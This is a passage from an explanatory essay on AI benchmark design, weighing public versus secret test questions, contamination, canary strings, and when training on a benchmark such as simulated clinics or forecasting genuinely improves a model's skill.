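People who favour open benchmarks argue that openness lets outsiders find errors, reproduce results and learn why a model failed. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) adds that closed tests do not stop developers from trying many versions privately and publishing only the best. The argument for keeping questions secret is that public ones soon enter training data, and then nobody can be sure what a high score means.

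Contamination in SWE-bench, whose problems were public, is an argument for keeping problems private, while the widespread errors in FrontierMath, which kept most of its problems private, are an argument for publishing them. Keeping problems private also requires trusting whoever holds them, which is harder to justify if that organisation sells or develops one of the systems it tests.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes keeping the current questions secret while publishing the procedure: who runs the benchmark, how they write questions, how they check for contamination and when they retire items. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) also proposes publishing every question after it is retired and having a rotating board from several institutions run the exam. Keeping questions secret until they are retired is a sensible compromise, but outsiders would find errors only after people had relied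 on the scores. Letting a few independent experts inspect the questions beforehand would reduce that risk.

Cole and colleagues released all of OWE-Bench's tasks and runs, so anyone can examine the eight scores they set to zero. Each file contains a canary string, a distinctive text that developers can search for to remove the file from their training data. This works only if developers choose to filter, so later models may have trained on the tasks, and their scores will need to be interpreted more cautiously.

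The clinic benchmark can be more open than most because its answers come from a calculation. Its builders could publish the method, the scoring program and thousands of examples, and keep secret only the seeds and a few kinds of clinic. These are much less expensive to replace than a hidden set of expert-written questions.

### When training on the benchmark is welcome

Suppose a developer trains an AI on thousands of simulated clinics until it stops treating the difference between patients who were phoned and patients who weren't as the effect of the call. This training prepares the AI for the test, but it also makes the AI a better adviser. Such training is welcome when no shortcut scores as well as the skill being tested, the practice items vary as much as real cases do, and the improvement carries over to problems outside the training set.

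Forecasting comes close to meeting these conditions. A developer can train a model on old questions with a proper scoring rule, then test it on events that have not happened yet. If its scores improve on many new questions, and it can't copy a market price, its probabilities have become more useful. Training on confidence thresholds has worked less well. A request for a short reply was enough to mislead Moon's fine-tuned model, which had probably learned the format of its training examples more than the rule.

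The clinic benchmark's builders can use questions like the earlier one about school letters to absent pupils to check whether training on the clinics improves causal reasoning more generally. If an open model trained on the public clinics improves by 30 points on new clinics and 25 on the school questions, most of what it learned is probably causal reasoning. If its school score rises by only three points, it has mainly learned how the clinic questions work. The check stops being useful once developers train on the school questions too, so the builders need to keep those out of the public set.
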